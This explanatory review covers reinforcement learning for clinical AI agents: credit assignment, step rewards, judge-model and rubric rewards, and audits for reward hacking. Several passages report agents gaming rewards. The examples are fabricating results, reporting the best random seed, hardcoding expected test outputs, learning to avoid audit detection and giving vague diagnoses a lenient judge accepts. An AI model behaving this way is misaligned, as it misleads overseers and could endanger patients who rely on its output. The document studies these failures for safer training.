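A variable calculated from several others gets the lowest of their values. For example, a "severity score" based on blood pressure at admission (1) and length of stay (0) gets 0, and the check rejects it. The check also rejects a calculated variable with no stated source. When the researchers gave the forbidden variables innocent-sounding names, a filter based on names went from catching all ten leaking runs to catching none, while the source check still caught all ten. The source check can miss a leak if a variable's source is stated falsely. Independent clinical experts have not yet validated the rules.

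A *trajectory audit* examines what the agent did as well as what it submitted. In *OWE-Bench*, language models read every attempt, and people checked each finding against the agent's commands and the grader. An attempt counted as an exploit only if the agent carried out the action and its purpose was clear from the commands. This standard doesn't penalize a model for merely thinking about a shortcut, and it doesn't depend on how much reasoning the model reveals. But it will miss exploits whose purpose isn't clear from the code, such as choosing a variable that happens to contain future data.

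Long attempts are hard to audit because evidence of reward hacking can be sparse. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) assembled 169 research trajectories containing reward hacks, including 128 in which the researchers had inserted the hacks. In the median trajectory, only 0.6% of commands were part of the hack. The natural cases included agents fabricating results, and repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting the best one.

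MedAgentGym's trajectories are short, so they should be much easier to audit. A reviewer could start with programs that print a constant, never open the patient data, or contain an expected test output. If developers include the audit's verdict in the reward, the agent may learn to avoid detection. They should then have a separate reviewer check some attempts and keep those results out of training.

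## Does rewarding the final answer teach a safe way of working?

Rewarding only the final answer does not reliably teach an agent to work safely. In a simulated diagnosis task, a small model trained this way earned a higher average reward but asked for less information, and it seemed to do worse on the few patients in real danger. Extra reward for informative questions helped on that task, but the right amount varied by task. In another medical environment, some training methods led agents to use their tools less and write longer answers.

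### One reward for many steps

Suppose an agent reviews a request to renew lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that may need a lower dose when the kidneys are failing. It looks up the latest kidney test, which shows a decline. It then looks up the patient's pharmacy, repeats the kidney lookup and lowers the dose. The new dose is right and earns a reward of 1. Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, the pharmacy lookup gets as much credit as the kidney lookup. In a failed attempt, a well-chosen lookup gets the same blame as the wrong dose that followed it. Working out which steps deserve the reward is the *credit assignment* problem.

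The problem shrinks over many attempts on similar patients, because the credit and blame given to the pharmacy lookup roughly cancel out. But dangerous conditions are rare, so there are few similar patients.

Poor credit assignment is especially harmful when the agent decides what to look up and when to stop. Stopping too early can miss an emergency, and asking for everything delays care. An agent answering a written exam question faces neither risk because the question already contains the relevant findings.

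A process reward can help, but if the developer adds a bonus for the kidney test to the attempt's total, GRPO still uses that total to credit every step, including the pharmacy lookup.

### Three tasks with a known best strategy

Murphy and Saenz studied this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* with three simulated tasks:

| Task | What the agent decides | Findings it can request | Possible decisions |
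|---|---|---|---|
| Medication refills | Whether to renew a blood pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller | 12 | 5 |
| Acute diagnosis | How urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5 |
| Dose adjustment | How strongly to treat a patient at risk of clots, bleeding or both | 6 | 3 |

Each patient has a hidden condition and a fixed set of yes-or-no findings. At every turn, the agent either asks for one finding or makes its decision, which ends the case. The reward is

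$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n$$

where *μ* is the hidden condition, *a* is the decision and *n* is the number of questions. *U* is a table, written by the researchers, of how good each decision is for each condition. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81.

Murphy and Saenz set all the probabilities in the simulator, so they could compute the best strategy exactly. An agent following this strategy considers how each possible answer would change its decision, and it stops when no question is worth the penalty for asking it. In the diagnosis task, it asks 3.9 questions on average and earns 0.161 more reward than the best fixed decision. The strategy maximizes the same reward used in outcome-only training, so an agent that learns to ask too few questions earns less than it could. This makes the failure different from reward hacking.

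MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, was trained with three forms of GRPO. Each run used 300 simulated patients, with a group of eight attempts for each patient.

**Outcome-only training** uses *R* as it stands.

**Step credit** adds a payment for reducing uncertainty about the hidden condition:

$$R_{\text{train}} = R + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

*H*<sub>t</sub> is the entropy, or uncertainty, over the possible conditions after *t* answers. It is 0 when one condition is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The coefficient λ sets the size of the reward.

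**Separate exploration** splits each attempt into two phases with separate updates. In the first, the agent can only ask questions, and it earns reward for findings that reveal the hidden condition. In the second, it uses those findings to make a decision and earns *U*.

The name "step credit" is slightly misleading, because the step rewards are added to the attempt's total reward, which GRPO spreads over every token as before. The step rewards also sum to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, so their total depends only on the agent's remaining uncertainty at the end.

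### A patient with abdominal pain

One test patient has abdominal pain and a hidden emergency. The strategies handled the case as follows:

| Strategy | Findings requested | Decision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 4 | Emergency treatment | 0.83 |
| Outcome-only training | 1 | Hospital admission | 0.17 |
| Step credit | 4 | Emergency treatment | 0.83 |
| Separate exploration | 8 | Emergency treatment | 0.71 |

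The last two rewards follow from the formula. The best strategy scored 0.83 after a 0.12 deduction for four questions, so the reward for emergency treatment is 0.95 before deductions for this patient.

The outcome-only agent's most common behavior here, in 6 of 12 attempts, was to ask one question and admit the patient. The step-credit agent requested findings in a different order from the best strategy but reached the same decision. The agent with separate exploration also reached that decision, after requesting several findings that weren't decisive.

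Murphy and Saenz chose these attempts as illustrations, and the one for step credit makes the method look better than it is. On high-risk patients, the step-credit agents asked only 1.1 to 1.5 questions on average.

Under this formula, a high reward on one patient also proves little. On this patient, an agent that ordered emergency treatment without asking anything would earn 0.95, more than the best strategy. It would lose reward on the many patients who don't need emergency treatment.

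### Why the average can rise while emergencies get worse

Murphy and Saenz tested all the agents on 60 new patients, with 12 attempts per patient, and scored them on *R* without extra rewards. In the table, a patient counts as solved if the reward for at least one of the 12 attempts is within 0.03 of the best strategy's reward.

| Diagnosis agent | Average reward | Moderate-risk patients solved | High-risk reward | High-risk patients solved | Questions |
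|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 26% | 0.160 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only | 0.285 | 38% | 0.098 | 33% | 1.8 |
| Step credit | 0.313 | 67% | 0.157 | 50% | 2.1 |
| Separate exploration, step 40 | 0.329 | 63% | 0.248 | 100% | 4.4 |
| Separate exploration, step 60 | 0.304 | 74% | 0.158 | 50% | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward by 0.034. About 60% of that gain (0.02) came from the agent asking about 0.7 fewer questions per patient. Its reward on high-risk patients fell by 0.062. Only two of the 60 patients were high-risk, so this lowered the average by just 0.002, and a developer who watched only the average would have seen steady improvement.

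One likely reason the agent learns to ask fewer questions, even though the best strategy asks more, is that every question reduces the reward by 0.03 but helps only if the agent uses the answer well. Suppose that acting correctly on a finding would add 0.20 to the reward, but the agent does so only one time in ten. The average gain is 0.02, which is less than the 0.03 penalty. Training therefore discourages the question before the agent has learned to use the answer, and once the agent stops asking, it has no more chances to learn.

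Step credit helped most clearly on the 35 moderate-risk patients, where the share of cases solved rose from 38% to 67%, averaged over three training runs per method. The gain in average reward is less certain because the two methods' results overlapped across runs. Even with step credit, the agent asked far fewer questions than the best strategy's 3.9.

The high-risk results are much weaker evidence because they cover only two patients. The 33% for outcome-only training means that two runs solved one patient and the third solved neither. (The paper's text gives 0.038 in one place, but its tables give 0.33.) With step credit, all three runs still solved one patient, but that difference could easily be chance.

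Step credit may even penalize the agent for finding a sign of an emergency. In an invented example, 3% of patients have an emergency, and a certain sign appears in 80% of emergencies and 5% of other patients. Finding the sign raises the probability of an emergency from 3% to about 33%. This finding is important, but it makes the agent less certain, raising entropy from 0.13 to 0.63. With λ at 0.2, the step credit for this question is −0.10. The agent can recover that credit by asking until the condition is clear, but an attempt that stops at the first warning sign gets less step credit than one that never checked for it. Murphy and Saenz recognize the broader problem that reducing uncertainty isn't the same as improving a decision. They suggest basing credit on the chance that an answer changes the best decision.

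Separate exploration solved both high-risk patients' cases at step 40, but Murphy and Saenz chose that version based on its results on the test patients. By step 60, it solved only one of the two cases and asked even more questions. Over-investigation was worst for low-risk patients, whose share of solved cases fell from 48% to 4% in the analysis of saved versions.

How bad this is depends on how much reward the simulator deducts for each question. Before these deductions, the final agent's decisions earned about 0.45 on average, compared with 0.38 for step credit. Separate exploration would have the higher average reward if the deduction were below about 0.027 per question, just under the actual 0.03. The simulator also deducts the same amount for asking about breathlessness as for a blood test, although the two differ greatly in time and discomfort in a real emergency department.

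### Too little and too much step credit

Murphy and Saenz varied λ in the dose-adjustment task, with one training run per setting:

| Training | Average reward | Questions | Attempts with one question | Reward for patients at high clot risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.022 | 2.76 | 74% | 0.396 |
| λ = 0 (outcome-only) | −0.012 | 1.40 | 91% | 0.627 |
| λ = 0.03 | −0.010 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.825 |
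| λ = 0.1 | −0.036 | 2.67 | 62% | 0.556 |
| λ = 0.2 | −0.091 | 4.10 | 31% | 0.446 |

A useful question in this task reduces entropy by about 0.33. With λ at 0.03, it adds 0.01 to the reward, less than the 0.03 penalty for asking. With λ at 0.1, it adds 0.033, which roughly offsets the penalty. With λ at 0.2, it adds 0.066, so the agent gains reward by asking even when the answer can't change the dose.

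At the 0.1 setting, the agent seems to have asked either one question or nearly every question available. If 62% of attempts stopped after one question, the others must have averaged about 5.4, and there are only six findings to ask about. Murphy and Saenz consider this setting the best calibrated because the agent's average of 2.67 questions is close to the best strategy's 2.77, but that average is misleading. The agent also earned a lower average reward than the untrained model, which already averaged 2.76 questions.

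The rewards for patients at high clot risk can mislead in a different way, because they were highest for the agent that asked the least. Murphy and Saenz attribute the similar result at λ = 0 to aggressive treatment based on little information. Such treatment helps patients likely to form clots but endangers those likely to bleed. A developer therefore needs results for both groups and a record of what the agent asked.

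### Starting from careful examples

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which could teach careful habits before reinforcement learning. In the refill task, Murphy and Saenz first trained the model to imitate good question sequences and then applied GRPO.

| Refill agent | Average reward | High-risk reward | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After SFT | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
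| SFT, then outcome-only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| SFT, then step credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

SFT produced the best results for the seven high-risk patients, but the agent asked too many questions about low-risk ones. GRPO raised the average reward by cutting questions, but the reward for high-risk patients fell below the untrained model's. Step credit delayed this decline but did not prevent it. At an early checkpoint, the high-risk reward was 0.205 with step credit, while with outcome-only training it had already fallen to −0.007.

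Murphy and Saenz also tested whether reinforcement learning could make up for missing SFT examples. When they removed every high-risk patient from the SFT data for diagnosis, the model never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO had no success to reinforce. With 30% of the high-risk examples kept, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts. Before further training, it could solve each of the 14 high-risk cases in a larger test set at least once in 12 attempts, although its typical attempt did badly. After further training, it solved only two of the 14 with step credit and five with separate exploration. Average reward on high-risk cases rose with both methods, so training reduced the worst decisions but didn't make the model reliably choose the right ones. Adding the missing examples before reinforcement learning looks like the safer fix.

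All of these patients are synthetic, their answers are always accurate, and no clinical experts have validated the values in *U*. Only the diagnosis comparison between outcome-only training and step credit used more than one training run, and every agent started from the same 4B model. The agents chose structured text actions from a short list instead of writing code. The study shows ways training can damage information gathering, but it can't show how often this would happen in a hospital.

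### When tool use gives way to long answers

*Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* (Jeong, 2026) describes a broader environment with 10 clinical domains, 3,631 tasks and 135 tools. The agent can check drug interactions, order laboratory tests or search 828,000 medical passages before submitting its final answer.

The environment's reward combines accuracy (weighted 0.25), process (0.20), safety (0.20), format and coherence. Most of the process score depends on whether the agent called the expected tools with the right inputs. A critical safety violation, such as ignoring a contraindication, limits the total to 0.1. But the environment gives the whole reward at the end, so GRPO again assigns every turn the same advantage.

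Jeong reports that multi-turn work tended to decay into long, single-turn answers with less tool use. He attributes this to the final reward, which doesn't show the agent what turns helped. It is easier to include the right answer by writing more text than by learning to coordinate several tools. An agent that calls fewer tools then writes more to make up for the missing results, and the longer text makes further tool calls less likely.

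His remedy adds a *teacher*, which is a slowly updated copy of the agent being trained. After an attempt, the teacher receives a hint based on whether the answer was right, such as "Reasoning appears sound" or "Revisit the differential diagnosis". The agent never sees the hint. Training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + 4.0\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the agent's word probabilities are from the teacher's at every turn. Jeong also changed the reward so that correct answers earn less as they get longer.

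Qwen3.5-9B was trained with either plain GRPO, the complete remedy, or an incomplete version of the remedy. Before training, the model got 52.6% of 307 validation tasks right.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Turns per task | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 62.0 at its peak | – | 7,700–10,800 tokens |
| Teacher periodically replaced by the current agent | 56.9 → 49.3 | 7.65 → 5.52 | – |
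| Slowly updated teacher, no hints | 53.8 at step 40 | 7.82 → 6.23 | – |
| Slowly updated teacher with hints, no length control | 54.5 → 49.0 | – | 91.7% of responses cut off by step 40 |
| Complete remedy | 61.1 at step 60 | 7.0–7.4 | 5,700–9,300 tokens |

These results support a narrower claim than the one Jeong makes. He gives figures for drops in the number of turns only with incomplete versions of the remedy, so they don't show that plain GRPO destroys tool use. Even after the larger drop, the model still took more than five turns per task rather than answering in one. The complete remedy kept responses shorter, but plain GRPO's best accuracy was slightly higher, by about three tasks.

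The remedy also solves only part of the credit problem. The agent gets a training signal at every turn, but the hint depends on the outcome of the whole attempt. If the lisinopril attempt succeeds, the teacher also sees an approving hint when it evaluates the pharmacy lookup. More detailed help isn't necessarily better. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a complete successful demonstration at every turn, and the trained agent did worse than the untrained model. The teacher rewarded copied actions even when they didn't suit the agent's situation. Liu and colleagues propose short feedback on what went wrong at each turn instead.

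Jeong reports that the untrained model with tools scored 78.8% on MedQA's exam questions, compared with 85.5% after plain GRPO and 87.1% with the complete remedy. On MIMIC-III tasks, which were scored by whether the agent made the expected tool calls, the remedy raised the score only from 62.1% to 62.7%.

Jeong's model card for a later release (FriendliAI hosts a copy) reports more conservative results from three evaluations of each model. MedQA accuracy was 80.96% before training, 83.69% after GRPO and 83.97% with the remedy, which therefore beat GRPO by about four questions in 1,273. According to the card, most of the gain over the untrained model came from submitting an answer more often. The share of runs that ended without an answer fell from 9.30% to 1.15%.

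That change amounts to about 104 extra answers but only 38 extra correct ones. If accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, nearly two thirds of the new answers were wrong. An exam score counts a wrong answer the same as a missing one, so it doesn't reflect the risk that a doctor might act on the wrong answer.

The median length of the released model's answers to open-ended questions also fell, from 196 characters before training to about 55 after. The card attributes this to a training signal that rewards committing to an answer.

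### What this means for agents that run code

In both studies, the agents drifted toward ways of earning reward that carried smaller penalties. Murphy and Saenz penalized every question, and their outcome-only agents stopped early. Jeong's runs without length control had no penalty for extra text, and the responses grew until they hit the limit. These pressures are fairly easy to predict from the reward formula, but their strength is harder to predict.

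MedAgentGym doesn't penalize queries and only limits an attempt to 15 turns, so its agents have less reason to stop early than the ones Murphy and Saenz trained. That would change if developers tried to save computing time by penalizing each extra step. Suppose checking an implausible result, like the false zero in the potassium example, corrects an error in one attempt out of 50, which adds 0.02 to the average reward. If each extra step lowers the reward by 0.03, even a perfectly trained agent would skip the check, although a hospital may not accept one avoidable error in 50.

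Jeong uses turn counts to track tool use, but they are less informative for agents that write code because one program can read six tables or none. A better measure is which tables and columns the agent's programs read before it answers. Comparing this measure before and after GRPO, with rare and dangerous cases reported separately, would show whether training made agents look up less.

The step credit that Murphy and Saenz used requires the exact probability of every hidden condition, which nobody has for real hospital records. Developers can still check simpler facts about the process automatically. For example, the environment could withhold the reward for a potassium order unless the agent had read the patient's latest potassium level. An agent might learn to read the level and ignore it, so developers should also rerun the task with a normal level and check that the agent no longer places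 the order.

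## What can serve as a reward when there is no single right answer?

When several treatments are defensible, developers usually have a judge model score each attempt against a clinician's recorded decision or a list of criteria. Agents trained on these scores earn higher ones, and in the best-tested case clinicians also preferred the trained agent's work. But the scores don't measure whether patients would do better.

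### Why a treatment plan has no answer key

A hypothetical 66-year-old woman has colon cancer that has spread to her liver. Her oncologist could start FOLFOX, a drug combination that includes oxaliplatin, which often damages nerves. FOLFIRI uses irinotecan instead, which is more likely to cause severe diarrhea. CAPOX keeps oxaliplatin but replaces a long infusion with tablets. All three are standard first treatments, and the choice may depend on whether she plays the piano or lives two hours from the hospital.

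Her record shows that she received FOLFOX, so an exact check would mark the other two wrong. The record also shows how she did on FOLFOX, but not how she would have done on FOLFIRI. It is hard to estimate that from other patients' results, because oncologists may have chosen FOLFIRI for people who already had nerve damage.

A developer can reward an agent for agreeing with the clinician, following a guideline or benefiting the patient, and these goals can conflict. Clinicians' decisions are available for every treated patient and reflect details that guidelines leave out, but an agent that copies those decisions also copies local habits and mistakes.

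*An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes GatorOnco, an agent trained to follow guidelines. Oncologists at the University of Florida annotated 395 cases, 79 of them for testing. During reinforcement learning, the agent looks up the 2025 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centers. Guidelines are easier to defend than one doctor's choice, but they often allow several regimens and can't cover every patient's circumstances.

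Benefit to the patient is the goal of medicine, but it is the hardest of the three to use as a reward. Nobody can observe the result of a plan that was never carried out, and estimating it requires comparing similar patients, preferably in a randomized trial.

### A colon-cancer record that the agent has to query

Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, used agreement with the clinician as the reward. Their data were the records of 950 adults treated at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), split into 665 for training, 143 for validation and 142 for testing. They call the reward *partially verifiable* because the record can confirm parts of an attempt but does not establish that the whole plan is the only right one.

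GPT-5.2 extracted each oncologist's first treatment plan and the reasons for it from the notes. It also turned the notes into a structured record and was told to leave the plan out. The agent starts with a one-line summary of the patient and asks for single facts, such as the cancer's stage or the result of a tumor gene test. It has five turns to recommend a treatment and can ask several questions per turn. A simple program rejects questions that call for a judgment, such as whether the patient is fit for chemotherapy.

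GPT-5.2 then reads the whole attempt and gives three scores from 0 to 5:

- *Information* depends on whether the agent asked for what it needed and stopped once it had enough.
- *Regimen* depends on how close the recommended drugs are to the oncologist's choice.
- *Reasoning* depends on whether the agent used the facts it found to justify the recommendation.

The reward is

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{info}} + r_{\text{regimen}} + r_{\text{reason}}}{15} - 0.2 \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{invalid}} - 0.4 \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{none}}$$

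The agent loses 0.2 if it takes any invalid action and 0.4 if it never recommends a treatment.

An exact match can score 5 for regimen and an equivalent regimen up to 4, while a different regimen of the right class scores 2. The instructions give CAPOX and FOLFOX as an example of equivalent regimens. If the agent recommends FOLFIRI for the 66-year-old woman, the judge has to decide whether that is equivalent too, and the decision changes the reward by 0.13.

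The reward also favors recommending something over recommending nothing. An attempt that recommends a dangerous drug and has scores of 4, 0 and 1 earns 0.33, while one that runs out of turns and has scores of 4, 0 and 3 earns 0.07. Chen and colleagues included only patients with a recorded chemotherapy episode, so the agent gets no practice in advising against drug treatment, such as when a patient is too frail to tolerate it. The judge ignores doses because the notes don't record them consistently.

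### Two different attempts with the same total

Suppose one attempt gathers all the right information but recommends the wrong class of drug, for scores of 5, 1 and 4. Another asks almost nothing but names the recorded regimen, for scores of 1, 5 and 4. Both total 10, so both get a reward of 0.67, and GRPO gives them the same advantage.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed a change to GRPO for such cases. Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) computes a separate advantage for each score, adds the advantages together, and then rescales the sums across the training batch. The table leaves out the rescaling step.

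| Information, regimen, reasoning | Reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 4 | 0.67 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 5, 1, 4 | 0.67 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 1, 5, 4 | 0.67 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 0.40 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The information scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so each contributes +1 or −1. The regimen scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so the one correct regimen contributes +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The reasoning scores are identical, so they contribute nothing.

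GDPO gives the attempt with the right regimen a higher advantage here because that success was rarer in the group, not because the regimen matters more to the patient. If two attempts had found the regimen and only one had gathered the information, the one that gathered the information would get the higher advantage. If the group contained only two attempts, scored 5, 1, 4 and 1, 5, 4, GDPO would give both an advantage of 0.

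Separate normalization can also magnify a judge's inconsistency. If the reasoning scores are 3, 3, 3 and 4, the 4 contributes +1.73, as much as the only correct regimen in the table, even though the regimen scores differ by four points and the one-point difference in reasoning may be noise. Chen and colleagues also treat format and completion as two more equally weighted scores under GDPO, so the penalties of 0.2 and 0.4 no longer determine how much those failures count in training.

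### How much of the gain is better treatment planning?

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with eight attempts per patient. They tested each agent three times on each of the 142 test patients:

| Agent | Reward | Information | Regimen | Reasoning | Made a recommendation | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.339 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 86% | 9.0 |
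| Llama, GRPO | 0.571 | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 96% | 4.3 |
| Llama, GDPO | 0.609 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 99% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.512 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 83% | 38.4 |

GDPO raised the reward by 79.60% over the untrained model and put the agent 18.82% ahead of GPT-5.2. Most of the gain over the untrained model comes from the three clinical scores.

The lead over GPT-5.2 is less impressive. About two thirds of it comes from the 0.4 penalty for ending without a recommendation, which GPT-5.2 did in 17% of its attempts. Those attempts presumably also scored 0 for regimen. If so, the average regimen score among completed attempts was about 3.25 for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 for the trained agent, much closer than the averages in the table. The agent prompt that Chen and colleagues print doesn't mention the five-turn limit. If GPT-5.2 wasn't told about the limit elsewhere, a reminder before the last turn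 might remove much of the gap.

GPT-5.2 prepared the reference plans, judged the training attempts and graded the test. It also took the test itself, so any preference for its own way of reasoning would have helped it rather than Llama. But Llama could have learned what GPT-5.2 rewards over more than 5,000 training attempts. Chen and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5.2's scores match oncologists' scores. The most useful addition to the study would be to have oncologists grade a sample of the stored attempts without knowing which agent produced them.

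Four oncologists were tested against the GDPO agent. They worked through 34 test cases in total, using the same interface, and earned an average reward of 0.573, compared with 0.600 for the agent. The agent's average over 34 patients alone has a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as only suggestive.

The oncologists' regimen score was 2.91 out of 5. Some of the shortfall may come from the unfamiliar interface, but the doctors probably also made reasonable choices that differed from the recorded ones. The agent's higher score of 3.38 shows that it predicts the treatments recorded at UCSF better than these doctors did, not that it treats cancer better. The agent is also prompted to recommend a treatment based on NCCN guidelines, so it will lose points for following them whenever the patient's own oncologist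 had a reason to depart from them.

The way the environment answers questions could teach the agent an unsafe habit of not checking which field an answer comes from. A retrieval program returns the name and value of the field in the record most similar to the agent's question. It has no minimum similarity, so it returns a field even when the requested one doesn't exist. Suppose the agent asks about BRAF, a gene that can affect the choice of drugs, and the record has only a result for KRAS, another gene. The program may answer with the KRAS result. An agent that overlooks the name and reads "no mutation" as the BRAF result could still match the oncologist's regimen and earn a high reward. An easy fix would be to set a minimum similarity and have the program reply "not recorded" when no field reaches it.

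The evidence that GDPO is better than GRPO is also mixed. GDPO achieved a higher reward with Llama and Qwen3.5-9B but a slightly lower one with GLM-4-9B, and each result comes from a single training run. According to the abstract, the GDPO agent asked fewer questions during training, but on the test patients it asked more than the untrained model. GRPO halved the number of questions Llama asked.

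### Simulated patients, and clinicians as graders

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, used invented patients instead of stored decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote most of the content of about 57,000 cases, each with a fixed diagnosis. One copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient, and another is the agent in training. In one case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips and takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause such swelling. The simulated patient is told to name the drug only if the agent asks for it. In the published attempt, the agent asks for the name, then recommends stopping the drug and referring her to emergency care in the management plan it submits for clinicians.

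The reward covers a whole consultation of up to 60 patient turns:

$$R = 3\left(\tfrac{2}{9}D + \tfrac{3}{9}M + \tfrac{1}{9}(I + C + N + S)\right) - P$$

*D* is diagnosis, *M* management, *I* history-taking, *C* communication, *N* documentation and *S* conversational style. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores each from 0 to 1 in separate calls. *P* is a penalty of up to 3. Inventing part of the patient's history carries a penalty of 2, and recommending a contraindicated treatment carries a penalty of 3, enough to cancel a perfect score. In the colon-cancer study, a model that makes a dangerous recommendation loses the regimen score, which is at most a third of the total.

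Liévin and colleagues first tested the agent with its training rubric, and they treat the results mainly as a sign that it learned to optimize the reward. On 200 cases with uncooperative or deceptive patients, missed warning signs fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. The share of cases with a contraindicated action fell from 21.5% to 16.5%, which could be due to chance, and the share assigned too low an urgency level barely changed. Failures this frequent would be unacceptable in a clinic, although the cases were designed to provoke them.

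Blinded ratings by board-certified physicians are better evidence. The physicians compared consultations by the trained and untrained models, both running in the same supporting software, on 97 cases written by clinicians. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases and the untrained one in 10.3%. They preferred the trained model most often for how completely it gathered information (90.7%) and less often for its diagnosis (66.0%). On the safety of the plan, they rated the two equal in 54.6% of cases and preferred the trained model in 42.3%.

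These ratings make it unlikely that the agent just learned to produce what its judge scores highly. They don't show how good either model is in absolute terms, and physicians may favor a longer consultation even when the extra questions don't change the treatment. The patients were also simulated. On AgentClinic, an outside benchmark with known diagnoses, accuracy rose by 4.2 points on one set of cases and 6.5 on another, but neither gain was statistically significant. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader is biased toward the trained model.

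### Criteria written for each case

A rubric reward replaces the single reference plan with a list of criteria for the case. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the format used in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations. Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, and a grader marks it as met or not met.

An invented rubric for the woman with colon cancer, whose tumor has a KRAS mutation, might look like this:

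| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends a standard first treatment for cancer that has spread | +5 |
| Asks about numbness before recommending oxaliplatin, or avoids the drug | +5 |
| Explains the main side effects | +3 |
| Recommends cetuximab, which doesn't work against tumors with this mutation | −8 |

If the score is the points earned divided by the 13 available, FOLFOX and FOLFIRI can both score 1. A plan that meets the first two criteria but adds cetuximab scores 2/13, or about 0.15. The rubric suits treatment decisions better than a single reference answer because it can give several good plans full marks and still give a poor plan a low score. Someone still has to choose the criteria and points, and the judge can be wrong about whether a plan meets the criteria.

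Judges' reliability varies by criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that judges agree closely with people on summarizing clinical text. But in another study, the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges helped little. It recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. That would also apply to a judge with a narrow task, such as the formula check in MedCalc-R1.

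A judge can agree with physicians most of the time and still be useless. If physicians consider 80% of criteria met, a judge that always answers "met" agrees with them 80% of the time but never catches a failure. For this reason, *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, looked separately at the criteria that physicians had marked as not met. It compared five judges on 6,853 physician-labeled items and chose gpt-oss-120b, which marked criteria as met 3.8 points less often than physicians did. For GPT-5, the gap was nearly 19 points in the same direction, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better-calibrated judge.

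*ClinConsensus* (2026) uses macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to accuracy on met and unmet criteria. The judge that always answers "met" would score only 0.44 in the example above. On 82,500 decisions, a GPT-5.1 judge scored 0.78 against a group of mostly junior physicians and 0.74 against a more senior group. A much smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.78 and 0.77 against the same two groups. These judges are useful, but they still make many mistakes, and an agent trained on their decisions could learn the wrong behavior from them.

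How well a model judge agrees with physicians also depends on the type of criterion. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which covers online consultations in China, GPT-5 agreed with physicians more on negative criteria (0.92 on a scale that corrects for chance) than on positive ones (0.77). Physicians gave credit for something done well more often than GPT-5 did.

A judge that is too strict does little harm in GRPO if it takes the same amount off every attempt at a case, because the group average falls by the same amount and the advantages don't change. A judge that is lenient toward one kind of answer does more harm, because training makes that kind of answer more common. Hua and colleagues saw this when their diagnostic agent learned to give vague diagnoses that its judge accepted. Developers should therefore compare a judge's ratings with physicians' ratings on attempts from late in training, as well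 as on ordinary models' answers.

A second judge offers limited protection against scoring errors. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which develops rubric-based rewards for health models, reached the same conclusions when it repeated its HealthBench evaluation with a different judge. Its results are therefore less likely to depend on one model's quirks, but both judges could make the same mistake. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with one another but not with people. This calls for caution because studies use agreement between judges as one measure of reliability, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field.

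Physicians don't always agree with one another, which limits how well any judge can match them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that disagreement depended mostly on the individual case and hardly at all on which physician did the rating. Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. Some cases that seem to have no right answer may therefore have one that depends on a missing fact.

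### What code can check

Code could compute more of these rewards than it does now. It gives the same result for the same answer every time, and a persuasive explanation can't change that result.

| Part of the reward | What code could check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether the agent retrieved the stage, gene results and kidney function before recommending | Whether this patient needed another test |
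| Treatment | Whether the drugs are on a list of accepted regimens and conflict with a recorded allergy or gene result | Whether a plan outside the list is defensible |
| Urgency | Whether the agent's urgency level is below the minimum set for the case | What the minimum should be |
| Reasoning and notes | Whether the laboratory values quoted appear in the record | Whether the facts support the conclusion |
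| Communication | The number of turns and exact repeats of a question | Whether the patient understood and felt heard |

The UCSF environment already logs every field the agent retrieves, so the information check would need only a list of required fields for each type of case. In ResidencyRL, the agent submits an urgency level and each adversarial case has a minimum level, but a judge model decides whether the agent met it. Comparing the two levels in code would remove one source of error. Code already applies the penalties for malformed actions and for conversations over 30 turns. Liévin and colleagues report that without the length penalty, the agent went through exhaustive lists of symptoms.

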